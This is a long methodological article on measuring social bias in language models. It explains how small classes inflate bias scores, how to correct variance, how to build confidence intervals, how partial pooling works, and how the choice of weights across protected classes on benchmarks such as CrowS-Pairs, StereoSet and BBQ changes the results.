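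The Claude models show a weaker version of the same pattern. Opus 5 is almost perfect on ambiguous questions but misses 18% of the disambiguated ones, and Sonnet 5 misses 28%. Individual crowdworkers correctly answered 95.7% of a sample of BBQ questions that included both kinds. Some of the models' success on ambiguous questions may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "unknown" when a question mentions a social group. Mythos 5.1 improves on Mythos 5 by almost six points on disambiguated questions without losing accuracy on ambiguous ones, which is consistent with better reading comprehension rather than more abstaining.

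A model can get a low bias score without understanding the questions if it abstains indiscriminately, guesses or always favors one option. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) call this "vacuous neutrality" in *Beyond Bias Scores*. They tested nine small models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on BBQ. All nine had bias scores within about 15 points of zero, but their ability to answer the questions varied widely.

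The Qwen2.5 models had some of the bias scores closest to zero, and Phi-3.5-Mini also had low bias. The models look similar on bias scores alone, but F1 on ambiguous questions was only about 16% for the Qwen2.5 models and above 90% for Phi-3.5-Mini.

In Qwen's case, the cause was mostly the model repeatedly choosing one option, not abstention. On disability questions, Qwen2.5-3B named the group that the stereotype targets about 154 times as often as the other group. This hardly affects the bias score over a balanced set of questions, because naming the targeted group is the biased answer to one question and the counter-biased answer to its opposite, so the two cancel. Parrish and colleagues paired the questions to separate stereotypes from a general preference for a label, and they warn that a score near zero does not prove a model unbiased.

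Disambiguated accuracy can reveal that a model abstains too much, but not how it would have answered the questions it declined. To study those answers, *Silenced Biases* (2025) uses refusal steering, which alters a model's internal processing so that it refuses less, and compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ambiguous BBQ scores for each protected class with and without steering. Users of the unaltered model would rarely see a bias that appears only after steering, so it belongs in a separate score rather than in the model's ordinary bias score.

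## Why do small classes exaggerate measured bias, and how can this be corrected?

Small classes exaggerate measured bias when a score keeps the size of a deviation but drops its direction. StereoSet's SS is a signed score, in which 45 and 55 indicate opposite leanings. The magnitude score |SS − 50| counts both as five points of bias. Random error tends to average out in signed scores because it raises them about as often as it lowers them. It cannot cancel in magnitude scores, because an error in either direction moves an unbiased model's score away from zero.

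Small classes have the largest random errors, so they show the most false bias, and a macro average gives them extra weight.

### How biased an unbiased model looks

Suppose a model has no bias and would prefer the stereotype on exactly half of an unlimited supply of items. Its score on n items has a standard error of 50/√n. When errors are roughly normal, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. Therefore

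expected |SS − 50| ≈ 0.8 × 50 / √n = 40 / √n

On CrowS-Pairs this comes to 1.8 points for race, with 516 pairs, and 5.2 points for disability, with 60. The bias that the model appears to have over all nine classes depends on when the evaluator drops the signs:

| Calculation | Apparent bias of an unbiased model |
|---|---|
| Distance from 50 in each class, then macro average | 3.7 |
| Distance from 50 in each class, then average weighted by class size | 2.9 |
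| Macro average of the signed scores, then distance from 50 | 1.3 |
| All items pooled, then distance from 50 | 1.0 |

Most of the inflation in measured bias comes from taking distances before averaging. Weighting classes equally adds to it, but a macro average of signed scores has little inflation.

The exaggeration is smaller for a model with a real bias, because random error rarely moves its score to the other side of 50. The next table gives the average measured distance from 50 for classes of two sizes.

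| True distance from 50 | Measured with 60 items | Measured with 516 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The inflation therefore matters most for models close to neutral, and it makes improvements look smaller than they are. If developers removed a real five-point bias on disability, the measured distance from 50 would fall only from 6.6 to 5.2 on average. The inflation also affects the Dutch model BERTje. Its size-weighted distance from 50 was 4.8 points, while a neutral model would average about 2.9 on a benchmark with similar class sizes.

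Pooling all items first can instead hide real biases, because those of opposite sign cancel. Adding more items would not reveal them in the pooled score.

### Gaps and maximum scores

Random error inflates the maximum bias across classes more than the average, because the class with the highest measured bias is often the one with the largest error. On CrowS-Pairs, a perfectly unbiased model's worst class would score about 9 points away from 50 on average, and the gap between its highest and lowest class scores would average almost 15 points. If the same 1,508 pairs were spread evenly over nine classes, that gap would still average about 11.5 points.

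LLaMA-65B's class scores range from 57.0 on race to 81.0 on sexual orientation, a gap of 24 points. A model with the same true score of 66.7 in all nine classes would still show a gap of almost 14 points from sampling error alone.

Hospital rankings have the same problem. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) reanalyzed the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the hospitals with the highest and lowest rates. The rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as expected from chance alone. A small hospital is therefore more likely to appear at either end of a ranking, even if its care is average.

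In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognize biased text, not how biased the models' own answers are. For each of nine demographic classes, they calculated the false negative rate, which is the share of biased texts that a model missed. They report the maximum gap, the largest difference in this rate between any two classes. They combined 12 datasets into one of 46,781 texts, in which physical appearance was the rarest target.

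Random error is unlikely to explain the largest differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B had gaps of about 0.60 when the prompt contained no examples, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large had a gap of 0.19. But random error could easily explain the order of the best models, whose gaps were 0.185, 0.189, 0.192 and 0.208, with 95% intervals between ±0.024 and ±0.073.

Those intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test items at random and recalculates the score each time. A bootstrap shows how much the gap varies but does not remove its upward shift. Majumdar and colleagues also found that models were consistently worse at detecting bias about nationality and physical appearance. This pattern is better evidence of a real weakness than any single maximum, although every model was tested on the same texts.

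Some metrics also grow with the number of groups for a reason unrelated to random error. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) reviewed 146 papers and sorted their metrics into three families. One family averages the differences between pairs of groups. Another compares each group with a background, such as all the examples together. The last applies a function, such as the range or standard deviation, to all the group scores at once.

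Three of these metrics do not average differences correctly. The False Positive Equality Difference and its false negative counterpart add up the groups' differences from the overall rate without dividing by the number of groups. The Disparity Score adds up the differences between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. With nine groups there are 36 pairs, so the result is four times the average difference. Dividing by the right number would correct this error, which would remain even with more data.

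Czarnowska and colleagues could apply 15 metrics to more than two groups, but only two of these are signed. They recommend using at least one signed metric because it shows the direction of the bias. They also ask researchers to report each group's result. An average can dilute a large gap that affects only a few groups, while a maximum depends heavily on the noisiest groups.

### Subtracting the random error

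Random error inflates the variance of class scores, but evaluators can estimate the excess and subtract it. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked this out for differences in a model's performance across groups of people, and the same algebra applies to class scores. They examined six summary measures: the difference between the highest and lowest scores, the ratio of those scores, the largest deviation from the mean, the average deviation from the mean, the variance, and an index from research on economic inequality.

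The first simulation divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and gave each group a known true accuracy. All six measures overestimated the true differences between groups. The error grew with the number of groups because each group was smaller. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model treats 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups, even when the true differences are the same.

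For the variance, the expected error has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ SE_c²

Here K is the number of groups or classes, and SE_c is the standard error of each one's score. The correction is to subtract the last term:

corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) Σ SE_c²

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. They trace the formula to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. Researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used the formula to separate real differences between studies from random error.

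The correction considerably changes the spread of class scores for some of the older models tested on CrowS-Pairs. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's nine class scores before and after the subtraction.

| Model | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| ALBERT | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 7.7 | 6.4 |

Random error could account for most of the variation between BERT's class scores and almost all of the variation between RoBERTa's. A chi-square test does not rule out equal bias across all nine classes for either model (p is about 0.16 for BERT and 0.11 for RoBERTa), but it clearly rules out equal bias for LLaMA-65B. The corrected values are uncertain because they depend on a variance estimated from only nine scores.

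Nangia and colleagues observed that religion was one of the hardest classes for all three models they tested, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. This agreement strengthens the observation somewhat, but all three models were evaluated on the same 105 religion pairs, so an unrepresentative set could have raised all three scores.

Putting an interval around the corrected variance takes a further step. An ordinary bootstrap draws new samples from data that already contain random error, so it adds a second layer of error. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap sample. For a group with n people and a bootstrap score of Y, written as a proportion, the amount is

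2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n²

They tested this "double correction" on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90. True accuracy either was 80% in every group or ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True accuracy | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
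|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups did not differ at all, the uncorrected intervals missed the truth every time.

They then applied the method to a classifier that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the test data, 86% of people were white, 0.9% were American Indian or Eskimo, and 0.1% were in the oldest age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate, the share of high earners that the classifier identified, differed across racial and age groups. After the double correction, both intervals included zero. This does not prove that the classifier treats the groups equally, since very small groups provide little evidence either way.

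The same subtraction also works for distances from 50. An evaluator can square each class's deviation, subtract that class's squared standard error, and average the results:

corrected squared bias = (1/K) Σ [(b_c − 50)² − SE_c²]

For an unbiased model, the result averages about zero. Opposite biases do not cancel, because squaring removes their signs before they are averaged. However, a single result can be negative, and squaring gives large deviations extra weight. There is no equally simple correction for a maximum or a range.

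### Adding more items

Larger classes reduce the random error itself, but the number of items needed rises quickly. For a score near 50, a 95% interval of ±h points requires

n = (1.96 × 50 / h)²

| Interval | Items needed per class | CrowS-Pairs classes that have enough |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 5 of 9 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 1 of 9 (race) |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | None |

Bringing the other eight classes up to 384 pairs would take 2,080 new pairs, more than the whole benchmark contains. Nangia and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs and kept 1,508 after checking. At that rate, crowdworkers would have to write about 2,760 pairs. Five other people checked each original pair, so the new pairs would need almost 14,000 checks.

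Comparing two models takes even more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference in one class, an evaluator would need about 1,570 items if the models' choices were unrelated. A paired test, which compares the models on the same items, would need only about 620 if the models chose differently on 20% of them.

New items also have to differ enough from the old ones. If the correlation between StereoSet items that share a term were 0.1, as assumed earlier, even an unlimited number of items about its 12 religion terms would carry no more information than 120 independent items. Matching 384 independent items would take about 45 terms, with as many items per term as now.

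### Intervals for small samples

An interval shows readers how uncertain a small class's score is, though it does not make the score more accurate. The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is justified for large samples by the central limit theorem (CLT) and can be too narrow when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

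They recommend treating the parts of a large benchmark separately, because a large total does not make the intervals for small parts reliable. For a single percentage, they found that two alternatives worked well. One is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible true score as equally likely. The other is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If x of n answers are stereotyped, the center of the 95% Wilson interval is

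(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

This is close to adding two stereotyped and two anti-stereotyped answers to the data, which hardly changes the result for a large class but moves the result for a tiny class noticeably toward 50.

The choice of interval makes little difference for most CrowS-Pairs classes. LLaMA-65B's disability score of 66.7, for example, has a usual interval of 54.7 to 78.6 and a Wilson interval of 54.1 to 77.3. The choice matters much more on BBQ, where a model may name a person in only a few answers. If all ten such answers in a class fit the stereotype, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

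Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions in simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single percentage and warns against the bootstrap at these sizes. To compare two models on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations a simpler method by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to run.

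Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A similar rule would leave out a BBQ class with ten scored answers, which is reasonable if the class's ratio is based on those answers alone. Such precautions are still uncommon. According to a review that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

Even if a model is unbiased in all nine classes, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine 95% intervals will exclude 50. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals that readers will consider together, reduces this chance by widening each interval. For a class with 60 items and a score near 50, the interval grows from about ±13 to ±18 points.

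For a magnitude score, computing the interval for the signed score first is safer. If 33 of 60 answers are stereotyped, the score is 55 and its Wilson interval runs from about 42 to 67. The distance from 50 could then be anything from 0 to 17 points, but reporting only the observed distance of 5 would make the bias look definite.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each class score toward a common mean, and it moves noisy scores furthest. It is a compromise between treating the classes as unrelated and assuming that they all have the same true score. A simple version is

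pooled score = w_c × b_c + (1 − w_c) × common mean

w_c = τ² / (τ² + SE_c²)

where τ² is the corrected variance between classes. If the classes really differ a lot, τ² is large and the scores hardly move. If random error could explain all the differences, τ² is zero and every class receives the common mean.

For LLaMA-65B, τ² is about 41 and the macro average is 70.9. Using these values gives the following scores.

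| Class | Items | Measured score | Weight on measured score | Partially pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race / color | 516 | 57.0 | 0.90 | 58.4 |
| Gender | 262 | 70.6 | 0.84 | 70.6 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 71.5 | 0.78 | 71.4 |
| Nationality | 159 | 64.2 | 0.74 | 65.9 |
| Religion | 105 | 79.0 | 0.72 | 76.7 |
| Age | 87 | 70.1 | 0.63 | 70.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 81.0 | 0.69 | 77.9 |
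| Physical appearance | 63 | 77.8 | 0.60 | 75.0 |
| Disability | 60 | 66.7 | 0.53 | 68.7 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 24 points to 19. The disability score moves almost halfway to the mean, while the race score moves only a tenth of the way. The disability score's standard error also falls from 6.1 to about 4.4 if the model's assumptions hold.

Partial pooling can change how two models compare on a small class. LLaMA-65B's measured disability score is 10 points lower than GPT-3's, but the gap shrinks to about 4 points after pooling moves each model's scores toward that model's mean. The macro averages change much less, to 70.6 for LLaMA-65B and 69.3 for GPT-3, so GPT-3 still looks less biased by that measure. Pooling makes the class scores more stable but does not determine how much weight each class should get in the average.

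The common mean can be either a macro or a micro average. If LLaMA-65B's scores moved toward its micro average instead, the disability score would stay at 66.7, because it almost equals that average. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a metric for how consistently a model's explanations serve different groups, uses the mean over all individuals as its target. It weights each group's own result by n/(n + λ), so λ acts like a number of imaginary observations at the common mean. For LLaMA-65B, the weights in the table correspond to a λ of roughly 40 to 60.

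Recent papers on evaluation favor partial pooling when samples are small or uneven. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes it as more stable than pooling all the data or none of it, particularly when sample sizes differ. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to compare two systems on three question-answering tasks, and pooling reduces the random variation for the task with few questions.

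Other methods draw on a wider range of data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates a group's result partly from groups that share some of its characteristics. This gave reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, which evaluators often drop or merge into a category such as "other". *SureMap* (2024) also combines data across groups and can use results that other organizations obtained with the same model. Sharing data between bias benchmarks requires care because StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use the label "race" for different things.

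### When pooling hides a real outlier

Partial pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets one class apart from the others. It can mislead if a developer has trained a model to avoid stereotypes about race and gender but has neglected disability. Suppose such a model scores 55 on eight CrowS-Pairs classes and 80 on disability. The difference is almost five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Pooling with the formula above would still lower the disability score to 72. If the evaluator had instead assumed from earlier models that classes typically differ by only three points, the disability score would fall to 63.

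Pooling distorts the score most for a small class that differs strongly from otherwise similar classes, which is the case evaluators most need to find. It can also make an unbiased small class look biased because the model's other scores are high. Evaluators can guard against both errors by publishing the measured score, its interval and the number of items beside the pooled score. They can also compare each class with the mean of the other classes before pooling, and leave a clear outlier unpooled.

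That check will miss moderate outliers in small classes. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals*, a simulation study based on Norwegian hospitals, found that small hospitals with unusual death rates could go undetected with every statistical method it tested. It cites a US finding that at least 500 patients per hospital is appropriate for identifying poor performers. That figure does not apply directly to bias scores, because their variance differs from that of death rates, but race is the only CrowS-Pairs class with at least 500 items.

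## Which weights should the classes get?

No set of weights is correct for every purpose, because each one answers a different question about the model.

| Weights | Question |
|---|---|
| Equal for every item (micro) | How often does the model favor the stereotype on a random item of this benchmark? |
| Equal for every class (macro) | How biased is the model if every class matters equally? |
| Shares of use or population | How often will people meet a stereotyped output? |
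| Extra weight for the worst scores | How biased is the model on the classes where it does worst? |

Health researchers face the same choice when they compare groups of different sizes. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) argues that the choice is moral as well as technical. It compares the choice to the US Congress, where the Senate gives equal weight to each state and the House of Representatives gives equal weight to each person.

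The argument for counting groups equally is that a group's moral importance does not depend on its size. If a society has decided that equality between racial groups matters, a disadvantage is just as serious when it affects a small group. The argument for counting people equally is that inequality between counties is unjust only because of the people who live in them. If every county had the same weight, each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, would count 500 times as much as each of the 10 million in Los Angeles County.

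The choice of weights can even change whether measured inequality rises or falls. Harper and colleagues measured differences in life expectancy between US counties around 1970 and around 2000. A measure with equal county weights rose by 21%, while one with population weights fell by 10%. The weights may not explain the whole difference, since the first measure compares each county with the best one and the second compares each with the national average. Estimates for the smallest counties are also very noisy. County estimates for the later period ranged from 62 to 96 years, even after the researchers excluded two counties with estimates of 4 and 102.

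Counting people equally would require weights based on population or use. The micro average instead weights each class by its number of benchmark items. CrowS-Pairs has 8.6 times as many pairs on race as on disability because of how crowdworkers wrote and checked them, not because racial stereotypes affect 8.6 times as many people.

### Equal weight for every item

The micro average has two advantages besides its small random error. It describes the test the evaluator ran, with no further assumptions. When the score is a simple percentage, the micro average also stays the same if someone merges two classes or splits one.

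The micro average's weakness is that the mix of items has little meaning outside the benchmark. To get StereoSet's profession, race and religion terms, Nadeem and colleagues collected every value that Wikidata, a public database, listed as someone's occupation, ethnic group or religion. They then removed rare terms and merged narrow ones, such as "assistant producer" into "producer". The gender terms came from a 2002 paper by other researchers. Each term received about 50 items, so keeping more of the narrow occupations would have increased profession's weight in the micro average.

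Nangia and colleagues paid CrowS-Pairs writers a bonus for covering several classes, and a larger or smaller bonus would probably have changed the class sizes. Writers could also start from a prompt, either a sentence from fiction or the opening of a short story. The team later dropped any pair if no majority of its reviewers agreed on a class. Each of these steps could change a model's micro average without any change in the model.

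The assumption that writers produce more examples of the stereotypes they encounter most often is a weak defense of the mix. The bonus was there to counteract that tendency, and Nangia and colleagues say their data represent only biases widely acknowledged in the United States.

### How the mix of items changes gender scores

The mix of items matters within a class too. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) asked why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often rank models differently on gender bias. They repaired or removed faulty gender items, which left 410 of the original 462. An expert then assigned each item to one of four components of gender stereotypes.

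| Component | Share of StereoSet's gender items | Share of CrowS-Pairs' gender items | Correlation between the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 22.9% | 7.0% | 0.79 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 43.5% | 34.8% | 0.48 |
| Roles and behaviors | 22.0% | 53.5% | 0.30 |
| Physical characteristics | 11.7% | 4.7% | 0.51 |

The last column shows how similarly the two benchmarks rank models on each component. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The results table lists 19 models, of which four are standard and 15 are versions that researchers had altered to reduce gender bias.

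The correlation over all gender items was 0.33 with the original data and 0.45 after the repairs. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then gave the four components equal weight, which amounts to a macro average within gender, and the correlation rose to 0.67. A second way of scoring the sentences gave a similar rise, from 0.35 to 0.57.

Individual scores also changed a lot. RoBERTa-base went from 60.3 to 70.0 on CrowS-Pairs and from 69.2 to 66.5 on StereoSet, so it now looked more biased on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet. The new weights also changed whether one treatment for bias seemed to work. With the original weights, BERT-base's score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 56.0 to 57.4 after the treatment, which suggests that the treatment made the model slightly worse. With equal component weights, the score fell from 60.9 to 58.4, which suggests a small improvement.

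These results show that the mix of items can matter as much as the model, but they do not show that equal component weights are right. With 19 models, rough 95% intervals for the two correlations run from 0 to 0.75 and from 0.31 to 0.86, so they overlap heavily. Many of the models are also closely related. Equal weights also add random error, because only about nine CrowS-Pairs items concern physical characteristics, and each one moves the balanced score by 2.8 points but the plain percentage by 0.5 points.

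Reweighting also cannot fix disagreement within a component. The two benchmarks agree least on roles and behaviors, which make up more than half of the CrowS-Pairs gender items. The components overlap, so the annotators assigned unclear cases by priority, with roles and behaviors first, then attitudes and beliefs, then personality traits. A different rule would have changed the components and therefore the balanced scores.

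### Equal weight for every class

Equal class weights make sense when someone wants to know whether a model treats protected classes fairly and has no reason to rank the classes by importance. A micro average gives larger classes more weight, even if nobody meant to treat them as more important. A macro average weights every class equally, which is a simple rule that readers can see and dispute.

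However, the rule's result depends on where we draw the borders between classes. Suppose we merge race and nationality in CrowS-Pairs, which is reasonable because StereoSet's "race" terms are mostly nationalities and countries. LLaMA-65B preferred the stereotype on 294 of 516 race pairs and 102 of 159 nationality pairs, so the merged class scores 396 / 675, or 58.7. The macro average over the resulting eight classes is 71.9, up from 70.9, although the model's answers haven't changed.

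| Model | Macro average, nine classes | Macro average, race and nationality merged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| RoBERTa | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 70.9 | 71.9 |

The size of the change follows from a short formula. If classes a and b merge into a class with score b_ab, then

new macro − old macro = (old macro − s) / (K − 1), where s = b_a + b_b − b_ab

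The merger has the same effect as deleting one class with a score of s. For LLaMA-65B, s is 62.5, which is 8.4 points below the old macro average, so the average rises by 8.4/8, or about one point. BERT's average barely changes because its s is 61.8, close to its macro average.

This merger leaves the order of the five models unchanged, but other ways of dividing the classes could affect a close comparison. GPT-3's macro average is 1.1 points lower than LLaMA-65B's. Merging gender with sexual orientation would reduce that gap to 0.5 points, and merging nationality with religion as well would eliminate it. No merger of only two classes would reverse the order.

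Some items could also belong to either of two classes. Stereotypes about Black women, for example, involve both race and gender. Nangia and colleagues asked writers to choose the single best label even for such items, and found that allowing several labels made the labeling much less reliable.

The borders between classes also vary between countries. *McBE* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of biases in Chinese society with twelve classes, including region, worldview and subculture. In a macro average over those classes, race would get 8% of the weight, compared with 11% in CrowS-Pairs and 25% in StereoSet. Taking the classes from the law would make the list less arbitrary, but laws differ and leave groups out. Lan and colleagues based some classes on Chinese labor and disability law, then added others that those laws do not explicitly cover, such as sexual minorities.

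### Does a point of bias mean the same in every class?

Averaging class scores also assumes that a point of bias is equally bad in every class. Any average has this problem, but it is most visible in the macro average, which is meant to treat classes equally.

The stereotypes differ in how much harm they do. Nadeem and colleagues ran StereoSet's stereotypes through a program that labels text as positive or negative, and it labeled 59% of them positive. "Asians are good at math" is one such stereotype. The words most characteristic of the religion items include both "forgiving" and "terrorist". A model could have the same score in two classes while favoring mostly flattering stereotypes in one and accusations of violence in the other.

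Severity ratings offer a partial solution. In McBE, six people rated how harmful each biased sentence was on a scale from 0 to 10, and the team discussed sentences whose ratings differed by more than 3.5 points. McBE uses the average ratings to test whether a model judges severity as people do, but an evaluator could also use them as weights. If the stereotypes in one class had an average severity of 8 and those in another had 4, a five-point lean in the first would count as much as a ten-point lean in the second. The weights would reflect the raters' views, and McBE's raters were Chinese graduate students.

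Even without differences in severity, there is a choice between measuring change in absolute or relative terms. Reducing a score from 60 to 55 halves the model's lean toward stereotypes, while reducing it from 80 to 75 removes only a sixth, yet both count as five points in an average. Harper and colleagues describe a case in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. Between 1990 and 2005, the gap in prostate cancer deaths between Black and white men in the United States shrank by 26% as a difference in rates but grew by 16% as a ratio.

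### Weights based on use or population

A company choosing a model for a particular product can weight each class by how often it will come up:

expected score = Σ u_c b_c

where u_c is the share of relevant requests that concern class c. Of all the weightings, this one comes closest to estimating the harm that users will meet. It can also lead to different choices for different products. The shares in the next table are invented, and the scores are from CrowS-Pairs.

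| Invented use | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: gender 30%, age 25%, race 20%, nationality 10%, disability 10%, religion 5% | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Advice on public benefits: race 40%, disability 40%, socioeconomic status 20% | 63.8 | 71.3 |

GPT-3 looks less biased for the hiring tool, while LLaMA-65B looks less biased for the benefits tool. Both results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in the product as it does on CrowS-Pairs. This is a strong assumption because users rarely ask a model to compare two nearly identical sentences. Weighting the classes by use corrects their mix but does not change the content of the test items.

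The main practical obstacle is counting how many requests concern each class, since a request for a job reference may involve gender or age without mentioning either. Each class's share of requests also changes over time. The bias itself may change the shares, since people who get poor answers may stop using the product, which would reduce the weight of the class in which the model does worst.

Population shares are easier to find but harder to use as weights. Everyone has an age, a gender and a nationality, so each of these classes covers the whole population. An evaluator would have to use the shares of the groups that the stereotypes target, such as older people or people with disabilities, and many people belong to more than one of these groups.

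Under either kind of share, a small minority has little influence on the average. If a class has 1% of the weight, a model could go from a neutral score of 50 on that class to choosing the stereotype every time, and its average would rise by only half a point. Harper and colleagues point out that population weights treat an inequality as more important when it affects more people. They argue for such weights on the grounds that these reflect changes in the population. If a minority group triples in size, its weight triples too, whereas equal weights stay the same.

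### Extra weight for the worst scores

An evaluator who cares most about the worst-treated class can report only that class's score. This prevents a model's good results elsewhere from hiding a serious bias. But the other classes then don't count, so a model could become more biased in eight of nine classes without changing its result. A power mean is a compromise, since it includes every class but gives the worst ones more weight.

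The best-known example comes from a 2019 contest run by Jigsaw, a Google company that develops software to detect toxic comments. Such software often gives high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention a frequently attacked group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) had proposed measuring this bias with the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

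For each group, they calculate three AUCs from different sets of comments:

- Subgroup AUC uses toxic and harmless comments that mention the group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value indicates false alarms about the group.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value indicates that the software misses toxic comments about the group.

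Borkan and colleagues did not combine the groups into one number. The contest did so with a power mean, as Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) explain in *HateXplain*:

M_p = ( (1/N) Σ m_s^p )^(1/p)

where m_s is the AUC for group s, N is the number of groups and p is −5. With p = 1 this is the plain mean. As p becomes more negative, the result moves toward the lowest AUC. According to *mlebench/competitions/jigsaw-unintended-bias-in-toxicity-classification/grade.py*, a scoring script from OpenAI's MLE-bench, the final score gave a quarter of the weight to the AUC over all comments and a quarter to each of the three power means. The script lists nine groups, including women, Muslims and people with a mental illness.

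Suppose eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.70.

| p | Power mean |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain mean) | 0.922 |
| −1 | 0.914 |
| −5 (Jigsaw's choice) | 0.888 |
| −20 | 0.781 |
| −∞ (lowest AUC) | 0.700 |

At p = −5, a small improvement for the worst group raises the result about six times as much as the same improvement for any other group, so a developer who wants a higher score has a strong reason to work on that group first. But the result is still 0.888, and a reader who sees only that number could easily miss that one group is at 0.70. Similarly, on real data, Mathew and colleagues' best model had a power mean of about 0.8 over ten communities, but its subgroup AUC for Asians was only about 0.7.

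The extra weight on the worst group also makes the power mean more sensitive to random error. If the ninth group's AUC has a standard error of 0.05, values of 0.65 and 0.75 would both be unsurprising. The power mean would be 0.862 in the first case and 0.908 in the second, a difference of 0.047. The plain mean would differ by only 0.011. This matters because the groups vary greatly in size. In the data behind the contest, 53,429 comments mention women, 2,499 mention transgender people and 1,291 mention heterosexual people. The contest's nine groups did not include the last two. Leaving out small groups reduces the noise but gives those groups no weight.

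For bias scores, where higher is worse, the exponent has to be positive. The next table applies p = 5 to the distances of the CrowS-Pairs class scores from 50. All the class scores of both models are above 50, so the two averages have no opposite leanings to cancel.

| Distance from 50 | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 16.6 | 17.2 |
| Macro average | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| Power mean, p = 5 | 24.5 | 22.4 |
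| Worst class | 31.0 (sexual orientation) | 26.7 (disability) |

GPT-3's lead grows as the worst classes get more weight, but so does the random error. The models' worst-class scores differ by 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 7, so a ranking by worst class is hard to trust on a benchmark of this size.

The choice of exponent is a moral one. Harper and colleagues illustrate the idea with four equally large groups whose smoking rates are 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. One common measure of inequality falls by 11% whether the highest or the second-highest rate drops by ten percentage points. Another falls by 16% if the highest rate drops by that amount, but by only 5% if the second-highest does. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first would prefer the second measure.

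Some health measures have an adjustable setting for how much weight the worse-off get, which economists call inequality aversion. Raising it made child deaths in Colombia look more unequal but hardly affected Guatemala's result, because the death rate among Colombia's poorest fifth was far above that of everyone else. Harper and colleagues object that researchers usually keep the standard setting without discussing it, although choosing it is as much a judgment as choosing any other. The same objection applies to using p = −5 without discussing it.

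### Should there be a single number at all?

Some researchers would rather not combine the classes. Borkan and colleagues argue that bias varies so much between groups that single metrics are "likely to obfuscate essential information". In their own results, an early version of Jigsaw's software had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0 on simple made-up sentences containing the word "homosexual". Its BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than chance, because it tended to score harmless sentences with that word as more toxic than toxic sentences without it. The plain mean of the three is 0.80, which would suggest a mediocre classifier and hide the severe, specific fault in an otherwise good one.

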